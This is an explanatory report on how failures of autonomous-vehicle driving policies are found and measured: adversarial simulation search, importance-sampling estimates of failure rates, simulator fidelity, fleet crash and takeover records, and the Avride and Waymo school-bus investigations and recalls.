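3. They adjusted the steering and acceleration of one attacking vehicle, step by step, to bring it into the path that the copied planner chose. The copy replanned as the attacker moved.
4. They sorted the attacks by approach angle and timing, and kept the closest attack of each kind so that the search would not settle on a single type.
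5. They calculated an escape path for each attack and rejected the 15% of attacks from which the car could not escape after a one-second reaction time.

They then rendered the remaining scenes and ran the original planners on them. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes (64%) and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50 (52%). These percentages measure how well the search worked and have no direct relation to a crash rate on the road.

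The copied planner, or surrogate, misses many failures. Seyam and colleagues compared it with the original on 5,119 real recorded moments. Their percentages imply that DiffusionDrive planned a collision in 68 of them and that the surrogate predicted 37 of these, or 54%. For SparseDrive, it predicted 47 of 82, or 57%. The surrogate also receives true positions, so the search targets decision errors. A pedestrian the camera network misses would still be in the surrogate's input. The scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, and only one attacker each.

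Successful attacks on the DiffusionDrive planner were mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those on the SparseDrive planner included both. Training on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive reduced its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, but training on scenes aimed at SparseDrive reduced it by only 6.7. Developers therefore shouldn't rely entirely on a library of scenes in which an earlier policy failed. A retrained policy may pass all of them and still have new weaknesses, so developers have to repeat the search.

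### Estimating how often failures happen

Importance sampling turns the results of altered traffic into an estimate for natural traffic. Testers make dangerous events more common and then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The events in a run x have probability p(x) in natural traffic and q(x) in altered traffic. If a run is 10,000 times as likely in altered traffic as in natural traffic, a failure in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

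Suppose a policy fails once in a million natural encounters. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures.

| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Runs needed | 100,000,000 | about 10,000 |
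| Estimated failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 in 1,000,000 |

A standard error of 10% means that the estimate falls within 10% of the true rate about two thirds of the time. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a number of runs sufficient for a stronger guarantee. For a 95% chance of being within 10%, the formula gives 2 billion natural runs or about 200,000 altered ones, which is still 10,000 times fewer.

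In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) used the method to test how an automated braking system responds when another car cuts in. They modelled the cut-ins on 403,581 lane changes recorded over three years, using the other car's speed, its distance and the time to collision. They then gradually shifted the simulated traffic towards more dangerous cut-ins. They estimated the probability of a crash at 7.4 in 10 million lane changes.

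Their estimate took 7,840 runs on average, compared with about 55 million in natural traffic, which they describe as 7,000 times faster. Finding the right altered traffic took another 24,000 runs, so the overall saving was closer to a factor of 1,700. (Their target was also looser than the one in the table, with an 80% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%.)

### Learning which moments matter

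Choosing altered traffic for a whole trip is much harder than choosing it for a single cut-in, because many vehicles make decisions at every moment. Reinforcement learning could in principle discover which decisions lead to crashes. But if a trip has 1,000 time steps and only five affect whether there is a crash, an ordinary learning algorithm still adjusts its choices at all 1,000 in response to the outcome, and the other 995 mostly add noise.

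In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained background vehicles only on the steps critical to safety. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, explains that the method discards long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected but keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. The trained vehicles create such moments more often, and importance weights correct the estimate for this increase. Feng and colleagues report that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient.

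Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied related methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. At each step, they scored every possible action of every nearby vehicle:

criticality = natural probability of the action × probability that it would lead to a crash

They changed the behaviour of only the vehicle with the highest criticality and let the others drive naturally. They multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, but capped the result at 10% for intersections and 1% elsewhere.

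About 3,500 laps of a simulated town gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the human rate in Michigan of 3.00 per million miles. The estimate leaves out runs in which the software got stuck.

### How an estimate can be precise and wrong

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered traffic can produce every failure that natural traffic can. Suppose a policy's only error is to turn left in front of a white van when the sun is low, and a tester runs 10,000 simulations with altered traffic that contains no white vans. None of the runs ends in a crash. The estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error calculated from the runs, because every run gave the same result. A tester who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the policy never fails and that the estimate is perfectly precise.

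A test in natural traffic that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 encounters without a failure rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000. The 10,000 altered runs provide no such bound for white vans, because the policy never encountered one in those runs.

A tester might question an estimate of zero, but probably not one that is half the true rate. Suppose the policy has two errors, each causing failures at a natural rate of one per million encounters. The altered traffic makes the first error cause a failure in 1% of runs, with a weight of 0.0001, as before. It leaves the second at its natural frequency, with a weight of 1. In 10,000 runs, the second error has a 99% chance of never appearing. The tester then reports one failure per million encounters with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is two per million.

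In the remaining 1% of tests, the second error usually appears once. That single failure adds 1/10,000 to the estimate, making it about 50 times too high. The method is correct on average over many such tests, but almost every individual test gives a wrong answer. Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result for failures at both ends of a bell curve. If the altered traffic moves towards one end, the estimate approaches the probability of failures at that end alone, and the error calculated from the runs does not show that the other end is missing.

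Testers can reduce this risk by giving each part of the range a minimum share of runs, such as 1%, even if the search has found no crashes there, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They could also run one test in ten in natural traffic, which ensures that no failure has a weight above 10. But this doesn't make the missing error much easier to find, because 10,000 runs would include only 1,000 natural encounters, which have a 0.1% chance of including an error that happens once in a million encounters.

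Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a network to mark out a region large enough to include every failure. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region, which may be higher than the true failure probability but should not be lower. The guarantee assumes that failures are monotonic, meaning that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails when every variable is more extreme. This is plausible for the braking system, since a closer and faster cut-in is harder to avoid. It is much less plausible for a learned planner, which might handle a very close obstacle but fail at a middle distance that was rare in its training data.

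Choosing road tests adaptively carries a similar risk. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles on Public Streets*, propose choosing routes and times of day based on their estimated risk and how much testers would learn from them. In a numerical experiment, this method needed 100 deployments instead of 564. They warn that the results can create "local confidence", which is justified only for the selected conditions.

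### Are unsuspected errors the most likely to be missed?

Which errors a simulation search can find depends on its criteria for danger. If people choose the variables, the search cannot find an error that depends on anything else, however many simulations it runs. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe cut-ins by speed, distance and time to collision, but not by colour or sunlight.

In Liu and colleagues' method, the simulator selects dangerous moments by estimating the probability of a crash with a model of human driving, so the search concentrates on situations that are difficult for people. If a learned policy brakes for a shadow or drives into a stopped van that any human would avoid, the model predicts no crash and the simulator leaves the traffic natural. The error can still appear, but no more often than in ordinary simulation. Many confident errors may be of this kind, since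 a policy can misunderstand a situation that people find easy.

Such a search can still find errors that people don't expect. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware could get stuck in a small roundabout after replanning its path around another car. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a fixed list of scenarios would be unlikely to include. The search had created many close encounters at the roundabout, and one of them happened to expose this different kind of error. The developers fixed it after Liu and colleagues reported it.

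Predefined tests also exposed some basic errors. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 types of scenario, and it passed six. It passed all 50 cases in which a pedestrian used a crossing but failed 26 of 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In one of these failures, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the car did not brake until it was very close. The simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all road users, so it had the information it needed to stop. Searching for unusual failures would be a poor use of time before a policy can handle such basic cases.

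Searching with a copy of the policy is better suited to finding unsuspected errors, because the policy's own reactions determine which situations the search pursues. Seyam and colleagues did not specify any types of attack in advance, and the search found six. But people still chose what the search could vary, which was only one vehicle's movements. An unsuspected error is most likely to go undetected when it depends on something that nobody thought to vary.

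### Whether simulated cameras are good enough

A failure in simulation is useful only if the policy would behave similarly on the road. A policy that drives from images must therefore be tested on realistic images. Simulators such as HUGSIM render these from reconstructions of real drives.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three end-to-end policies on real nuScenes recordings and on reconstructions of the same scenes. Each policy's open-loop errors were very close on the two. This is good evidence that the rendering is accurate along the recorded route. It is weaker evidence about what happens once a policy has left that route, as policies about to crash often have, because the simulator must then render views that no camera recorded.

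Results can also vary between versions of one simulator. Look notes that UniAD scores between 25.7 and 34.5 across published versions of HUGSIM. The versions differ in scenarios and scoring, so this range does not measure image quality. But it is almost as large as the gap of about 10 points between UniAD's own planner and the best textbook planner in Look's experiment, so comparing two policies with scores from different versions could easily rank them in the wrong order.

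On the same 436 scenarios, Look measured an average score of 32.0 for UniAD and an independent evaluation measured 32.1. In the hardest group of scenarios, however, the scores were 9.6 and 6.3, so results can differ even when the averages are similar. The hardest scenarios matter most in a search for failures, and their results seem to be the least repeatable, at least in relative terms.

Testers may also have to change the policy's inputs. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests the network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with its weights unchanged. The network has no input for a route, so the experimenters converted each navigation command into a request to turn. If the car then turns badly, the cause could be the policy or the conversion.

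### How the other road users behave

In *Lao Siji*'s tests with the AlpaSim simulator, the other road users only repeat their recorded movements, so a vehicle that sensibly slows down may be hit from behind by a car that would have braked in reality. If simulated drivers do react but always give way, a policy can cut in dangerously without causing a crash.

This choice can reverse the order of two planners. Look collects published scores for a set of difficult scenarios in the nuPlan simulator:

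| Planner | Traffic repeats its recording | Traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 76.0 | 69.2 |

The learned planner is 11 points better than the other planner when the traffic replays its recording, but 6 points worse when the traffic reacts. Both planners received the true positions of the other vehicles, so neither sensors nor rendering can explain the reversal.

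Liu and colleagues made their simulated drivers fallible by giving each one a probability of briefly failing to notice other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The probabilities had been calibrated with the same crash data, so the match shows that the calibration worked but not how well the simulator predicts the crash rate of an automated vehicle. Such a vehicle's mistakes may provoke reactions that are rare in traffic between people.

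### From simulation to the test track

A more direct check is to run the same policy in simulation and in a real vehicle. Liu and colleagues installed Autoware in a Lincoln and ran it on the track they had simulated, adding computer-generated traffic to its input. They observed a variety of crashes and describe them as consistent with the simulated ones, but the comparison is qualitative. In both simulation and the track test, they bypassed perception and gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles. The track test therefore checked the decisions and the vehicle's real movements, but not the sensors.

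Simulators often use a simple vehicle model that ignores skidding, so they can miss some crashes. A car at 15 metres per second stops in 14 metres if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but needs 28 metres if a wet road halves its braking. A planner that leaves a 20-metre gap would therefore be safe with full braking but crash on the wet road. Engineers can check for this problem by recording both the braking the planner requested and the braking the car achieved.

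The same team also tested a Tesla with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if these were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in such situations. Checking a simulator against this result would also require simulated runs of the same software.

A simulator is easiest to check with a bad policy. Measuring a crash rate to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes. That would mean 33,000 miles of ordinary driving at Autoware's estimated rate, which a small fleet could manage if crashing were acceptable, and 33 million miles at the human rate. A developer can therefore confirm a simulator's predictions about frequent failures long before its predictions about the rare ones that remain in a good policy. Agreement on frequent failures is encouraging,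 but the rare ones may have quite different causes.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

A reconstructed scene contains only what was recorded, plus any objects the tester inserts. A driving world model is more flexible. It is a neural network that has learned from recordings how scenes develop, and it generates new camera images from its previous ones and a description of the scene. The tester can use the description to request rain, a different road layout or an extra vehicle.

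An end-to-end policy converts camera images into internal features and then plans from those features. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts how the features will change as the car moves and passes them directly to the planning part, without generating images. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, which makes large searches much faster, but FlowSim cannot expose errors that the policy would make when converting new images into features.

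World models have a related weakness if they learn from the same recordings as the policy. If those recordings lack a rare event, the simulator may be unable to generate it, and the policy will do well in simulation because the difficult case is missing. Waymo's shared foundation model may carry this risk. In research, Seyam and colleagues' video model and the planners they tested with it all learned only from nuScenes.

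A simulator that shares training data with the policy can still combine familiar things in new ways, and a new combination may be enough to expose an error. The simulator could also have learned from recordings that the policy did not use, so the overlap between their training data is worth measuring.

Testers could measure the overlap by collecting real events in which the policy drove badly and withholding them from the simulator's training. They would then check whether the simulator can produce each event on request, whether the policy makes the same mistake in it, and how often the event appears without a request. They could repeat the test with a simulator trained on another company's recordings. If that simulator exposed many more of the errors, the shared data would be a likely cause of the overlap.

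Existing measurements cover parts of this. Cui and colleagues compared requested runs with realised ones, which tests whether a neural simulator can produce what somebody asks for. The comparison does not cover events that nobody thinks to request, and it does not measure blind spots that the simulator and policy share. Waymo's descriptions of its system do not include a measurement of shared blind spots either.

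Recordings from other sources should reduce the overlap. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes its traffic from sensors installed at real intersections and recreates both the traffic and the intersections in the CARLA simulator. Roadside sensors record road users that no test vehicle met. But they cover only the places where they are installed, so a developer looking for rare events across a whole city still depends largely on its own vehicles' recordings.

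## What fleet records show

Engineers and regulators who monitor a fleet of automated vehicles mainly review records of events such as takeovers, crashes and calls for help. A confident error appears in these records only if it causes such an event.

| Record | What triggers an entry | Would a confident error trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement by the system | The software detects a fault or leaves its ODD | No |
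| Takeover by the safety driver | A person dislikes what the vehicle is doing | Only if the person notices in time |
| Request for remote assistance | The vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage | No |
| Immobilization report | A driverless vehicle gets stuck and a person has to intervene | No |
| Crash report | A crash | Only if the error ends in one |
| Police notice | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | Only if the error is illegal and an officer is there |
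| Shadow mode | A silent policy's plan differs from what the human driver did | Usually, among many harmless differences |

A vehicle starts a system disengagement or requests remote assistance when its software detects trouble. If a policy mistakes a dangerous gap for a safe one, the software detects no trouble and the vehicle drives on. Under California's rules, a remote assistant can also tell a vehicle to stop, but would have to be watching it at that moment.

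### How much time a safety driver has

A safety driver has to notice a confident error from the vehicle's movement, and a bad lane change begins exactly like a good one.

Suppose two cars, each 1.9 metres wide, drive side by side in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide, with 1.6 metres between them. If one changes lane in four seconds, it moves sideways at about 0.9 metres per second on average and touches the other after about 1.8 seconds. If it swerves across in two seconds, they touch after about 0.9 seconds. Before then, the driver has to realise that the car is leaving its lane, remember or check that another car is there, and steer back. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds for this has only about 0.3 seconds to spare in the first case and is too late in the second.

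If a safety driver took over before every doubtful lane change, the test would be less useful, because nobody would learn what the policy would have done.

Drivers may also get worse at catching errors as the policy improves. Zhao and colleagues expect improvements in the learned part of the system to make drivers less able to take over when needed, because they will trust the vehicle more and pay less attention to the road. Suppose, for example, that a policy makes ten dangerous errors a month and the driver catches eight. After an update it makes five, but the driver is less attentive and catches only two. Recorded takeovers have fallen by 75%, but uncaught errors have risen from two to three.

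### What California asks for instead of disengagements

California's new rules replace disengagement counts with reports of takeovers prompted by a system failure. According to the California DMV, companies had asked for this measure and collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that other measures were more relevant to safety.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test with safety drivers to report these takeovers every month. Each report gives the time, the location and the cause in plain language. Possible causes include software, hardware, weather, roadworks and the actions of other road users. A company must report a takeover even if its simulations suggest that nothing would have happened without it, so it cannot use its own simulator to decide which takeovers to report.

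A bad lane change by a planner working as trained might fit under "software", but the company enters a cause only after deciding that a system failure occurred.

California requires companies testing without a driver to report immobilizations every month. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking and miles travelled among the other data the state now collects. An earlier draft of the regulations would have required applicants for driverless permits to explain what led to each braking event and what they had done about it. The department dropped this requirement because of the manual work involved, although it can still ask about any incident. The braking data will therefore show where a vehicle braked hard, but not whether it had a good reason to.

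After a collision or a reported system failure, the department may ask for up to 30 seconds of data from before the event, including the steering and braking commands and camera footage with boxes around the objects the system was tracking. Of the department's new powers, this is the most useful for telling sensing errors from decision errors. If the footage shows a box around a van in the next lane and the commands show the vehicle steering towards it, the system detected the van but still planned a path into it. If there is no box around the van, the system failed to detect it. Vehicles must store the sensor data for the 30 seconds before every collision, and companies must keep it for three years.

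### Police notices and city records

A police officer can see a car run a red light regardless of how confident its driving policy was. Traffic enforcement records are therefore among the few that can include a confident error that did not lead to a crash.

Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* describes a case in which San Bruno police stopped an autonomous vehicle after an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because there was no human driver to cite. Since July 1, 2026, California officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

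The number of notices will depend on where the police are. The San Bruno officers were already on the street for a drink-driving operation. If an officer sees one in 500 of a fleet's illegal manoeuvres, an error that the fleet makes 100 times a year has an 18% chance of producing at least one notice that year. A legal but dangerous manoeuvre, such as driving too fast for the fog, may never produce one.

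The city of Austin keeps a public dashboard of incidents with autonomous vehicles, which listed 31 for the first months of 2026, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Dallas had no equivalent, although several companies' vehicles were driving there, so an error that appeared on Austin's dashboard could remain unknown to the public in Dallas.

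### Crashes with a safety driver on board

The largest public record comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its standing general order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads. The order covers automated vehicles, including prototypes, and driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. California requires the same reports for crashes in the state, and will continue to if the federal government withdraws the order.

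Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 for NHTSA. The automated system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before each crash, so a crash counts even if the safety driver took over a second before it.

Espeland's yearly percentages imply that about 400 of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes happened with a safety driver on board. In about two thirds of these, the automated system was still driving at impact. In a little over a fifth, the safety driver had deliberately switched it off.

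In many crashes, somebody else hit the automated vehicle, so the crash record is less bad than it sounds. The table lists three types of crash with a safety driver on board.

| Crash | System still driving | Driver had switched it off | System off for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, other vehicle hit the automated one | 29 | 16 | 6 |
| Sideswipe, automated vehicle hit the other one | 1 | 8 | 1 |
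| Automated vehicle hit something ahead | 21 | 10 | 7 |

The 29 sideswipes in the first row are weak evidence of any error. In one driverless crash, for example, a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing SUV.

The 21 crashes in the last row are more relevant. In each, the vehicle drove into an object, a parked vehicle, a pedestrian or an animal, and neither the system nor the safety driver ended automated driving first. Some may have been confident errors and others unavoidable, such as when an animal ran out. The counts don't show whether the vehicle had started to brake.

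The second row is harder to interpret because in eight of the ten cases, the safety driver had switched the system off before the vehicle hit a neighbouring vehicle. The driver may have reacted too late to a bad manoeuvre by the system, or may have caused the crash by steering away from something else. To tell which, an investigator would need the path the system was planning when the driver took over.

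Safety drivers were on board in about 95% of the recorded light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and about 11% in the first half of 2025, as more of the driving became driverless. In a driverless vehicle, a confident error that harms nobody may go unrecorded unless a passenger or bystander complains.

### Avride's lane changes

Avride, a robotaxi developer, operates vehicles in Dallas and Austin with a safety driver in the driver's seat. It has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026, after reports of 16 crashes in a fleet of about 200 vehicles.

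NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports that the automated system was driving under human supervision in all 16 crashes. Videos showed vehicles changing lanes into or in front of others close beside them, failing to slow for stopped vehicles, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. NHTSA suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

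KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) found only one crash record that mentions the safety monitor trying to intervene. In another crash, an Avride vehicle merged into a van while avoiding a truck.

The list contains only crashes, not the occasions when a monitor prevented one, so it cannot show how often Avride's monitors fail. If the vehicles had attempted 320 dangerous manoeuvres and the monitors had stopped 95% of them, there would still be 16 crashes, all with a monitor who did not stop the vehicle. The public record does not include the number of successful interventions. Avride told The Autopian (*This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes with safety drivers*) that its incidents were becoming rarer relative to its mileage, but would not say whether human intervention could have prevented the crashes.

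Avride also said that most of the vehicles were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events, according to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*. This may be true of some crashes, but it does not explain those in which a vehicle changes lanes into a car beside it.

In its later recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride acknowledges that its system could move sideways towards another vehicle without yielding or leaving enough room. It attributes this to conditions in which the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". It adds that the manoeuvres could begin with so little warning, whether or not the indicator was on, that the operator had too little time to prevent a collision. Avride is describing a confident error in its own system, but it does not explain in the filing how it measured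 confidence.

It is also unclear from the filing whether the system failed to detect the other vehicles or detected them and moved over anyway. As a remedy, Avride restricted sideways manoeuvres and made the system refuse a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. The second restriction can only work if the system can detect the conflict, so at least some of the errors were probably in its decisions.

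The dates show how a pattern can stay unnamed while a company deals with its parts:

1. Between January 5 and March 26, 2026, Avride released three software updates that it says fixed the problem. The last reached the whole fleet on April 27.
2. On June 26, NHTSA asked for information about the incidents and about a specific set of behaviours, including failing to yield when changing lanes.
3. Avride then reviewed the incidents together, along with disengagements and near misses.
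4. On August 13, its safety team identified the sideways manoeuvres as a single condition, which led to a recall of all 223 vehicles.

Avride told The Autopian that it had analysed every incident as it happened, but its chronology suggests that the common cause was identified, or at least officially recognised, only when somebody compared the incidents. The near misses and disengagements that helped to reveal the cause were in the company's own files, so no outsider could have compared them.

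Even the basic counts are uncertain. Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents cited by NHTSA, but the document that opened the investigation refers to 16. NHTSA has also begun an audit because Avride reported no injuries in some crashes where police recorded them, according to *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries*. The audit may find an innocent explanation, such as injuries reported only later. But any injury rate calculated from the federal data depends on companies reporting injuries correctly.

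### Running a policy silently

In shadow mode, a human drives while the learned policy receives the same sensor data and plans its own path without controlling the car. The software records moments when the plan and the human's driving differ by more than a threshold. It does this even when there is no crash and the policy is confident in its plan, so shadow mode can flag a confident error that a disengagement record would miss.

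The number of flags makes dangerous errors hard to find. Suppose a fleet compares the policy's plan with the human's driving at 10 million moments and flags the 1% where they disagree, which gives 100,000 flags. Most of these disagreements are harmless, such as passing a parked van a little earlier or later. If 20 of the policy's plans are dangerous and the human did something different in 18 of those cases, only about one flag in 5,600 is a dangerous error. Engineers who review the most uncertain plans first will reach the confident errors last.

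In the other two cases, the human made the same mistake as the policy, for example by rolling through a stop sign, so the software flagged nothing. Disagreement between the human and the policy also doesn't prove that the policy was wrong, since the human may have been speeding while the policy planned to slow down.

Engineers can sort the flags better by running the policy in simulation from each flagged moment to see what happens. They can also group the flags by place and scenario, because eighteen plans to drive through the same closed lane are much easier to recognise as an error than eighteen scattered disagreements.

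Shadow mode is an open-loop test, so an error that develops over several seconds of the policy's own driving may not appear. The method also needs human drivers, so it suits a carmaker with many customers better than a robotaxi company whose vehicles drive themselves.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Researchers can test such a claim by dividing a fleet's crashes by its miles and comparing the result with the human rate for the same kind of crash on similar roads.

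Raw crash counts don't show which company's vehicles crash more often per mile. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California's figures for 2026, or 94%. Waymo's crash rate would be less than half that of the other companies combined if it drove 97% of the autonomous miles, but about 2.6 times theirs if it drove 85%. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell. That analysis used federal data and was independent of Waymo.

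Human drivers often settle a scraped bumper without telling the police, whereas a robotaxi company may have to report the same contact to NHTSA. In Espeland's data, the automated vehicle was the one struck in 95% of 201 crashes that mostly involved a vehicle reversing. Including such crashes could make a fleet look worse than human drivers because more of its minor crashes are on record.

Comparing only injury crashes reduces this problem, but leaves fewer events to count. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had 100 on the same roads. The fleet's rate is 80% lower, and if we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 88% lower. This would be strong evidence of a real benefit. The same mileage would be of little use for comparing deaths, since human drivers would cause only about one over that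 distance.

Tesla's figures are particularly hard to compare because a crash rate for FSD (Supervised) measures the system and its human supervisor together. Drivers may prevent many errors by taking over. Federal crash reports don't count those takeovers, and California's monthly reports cover permitted tests of autonomous vehicles, not private owners supervising their cars. A low crash rate could therefore reflect a good policy, attentive drivers, or both.

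Tesla's vehicles without a supervisor avoid this ambiguity but have a shorter record. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. After one day, a fleet has driven too few miles to be usefully compared with human drivers, although a single recording might show a serious error.

### A low injury rate with a repeated error

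A fleet's injury rate adds up the harm from all its errors and from other people's mistakes. An error contributes in proportion to how often it happens and how often somebody gets hurt:

expected injury crashes from an error = M × e × q × h

As in the road-testing formula, M is the distance, e the number of encounters per mile and q the chance of erring in an encounter. The new term, h, is the chance that an error injures someone.

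Suppose the policy of the fleet with 20 injury crashes in 100 million miles a year always misreads one unusual layout of traffic lights and drives through red. The fleet meets this layout 200 times a year, but the junctions are usually quiet, and only one error in 200 injures anyone. The error therefore causes one injury crash a year on average, and there is a 37% chance that it causes none in a given year.

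The fleet is still 80% safer than human drivers by this measure, even though it runs a red light every time it encounters the layout. The total can also fall while the error causes more crashes. If the fleet encounters the layout 400 times a year, the error causes an average of two injury crashes a year. If engineers prevent seven other injury crashes over the same period, the yearly total falls from 20 to 14.

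Waymo's crash rate was falling when California barred it from freeways because of what the DMV called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo said the recent incursions involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its injury rate.

Injury totals are also almost useless for checking whether a repair worked. If the engineers fix the traffic-light error, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 20 a year to 19. The fleet would need about 156 years of driving before the repair and another 156 after it to distinguish that change from chance at two standard errors. Checking how the vehicles behave at the junctions would take about a week, in which the fleet would meet the layout roughly four times. Since the old policy always drove through on red, even one correct stop would be evidence that something had changed.

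## Investigated failures on public roads

A repair is easy to check when the old error happened every time, as in the traffic-light example, but much harder when the error happened only sometimes or when several errors can have the same result. Three cases involving Waymo and one involving Tesla show how companies and regulators found errors on American roads and how well the repairs worked.

The public records are mostly recall filings, which manufacturers write, and short documents from regulators. They summarise what happened but don't include the uncertainty the system recorded at the time, and we can seldom tell from them whether a learned component made the decision. We can therefore call these errors confident only in the behavioural sense. Regulators investigated these cases because something had visibly gone wrong, so the cases are evidence that errors can escape testing, but not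 of how often they do.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), why some of its cars moved off while waiting for school buses. The cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On August 20, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it moved.

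These cars had detected the bus, so the error was in their decision-making and began with a misprediction. It also fits the behavioural sense of a confident error. The first stop was the correct response to the bus, not a sign of doubt, and the filing records no request for help before the cars moved off.

The feature for priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour until Waymo changed another part of the software in that release. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of those miles could have exposed an error that appeared only in August. An update can therefore make earlier miles less informative.

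Waymo could have tested the August release with school buses and still missed the error. A simulated test that ends with a pass as soon as the car stops would end before the error occurs. The filing does not describe how Waymo tested the release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and down the other side, near students who were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of this, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

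According to Education Week (2026), cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the school district reported them to the police. The cameras record a passing car regardless of how confident its driving policy is. They made r in the road-testing formula, the chance that somebody recognises an error, unusually high. The same error could have gone largely unnoticed in a city without such cameras.

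Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If driven on the same mix of roads at the same times of day, California's 500,000-mile test for heavy vehicles would have had about a one in three chance of producing such a citation.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in the number of cars passing buses. After validating a correction, Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The new software was supposed to prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way.

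Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had told the district about the software update. Some of the cars involved may not have received it yet, since Waymo was installing it gradually.

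The district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while students were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The district said that Waymo refused to stop driving at those times, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In one incident, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

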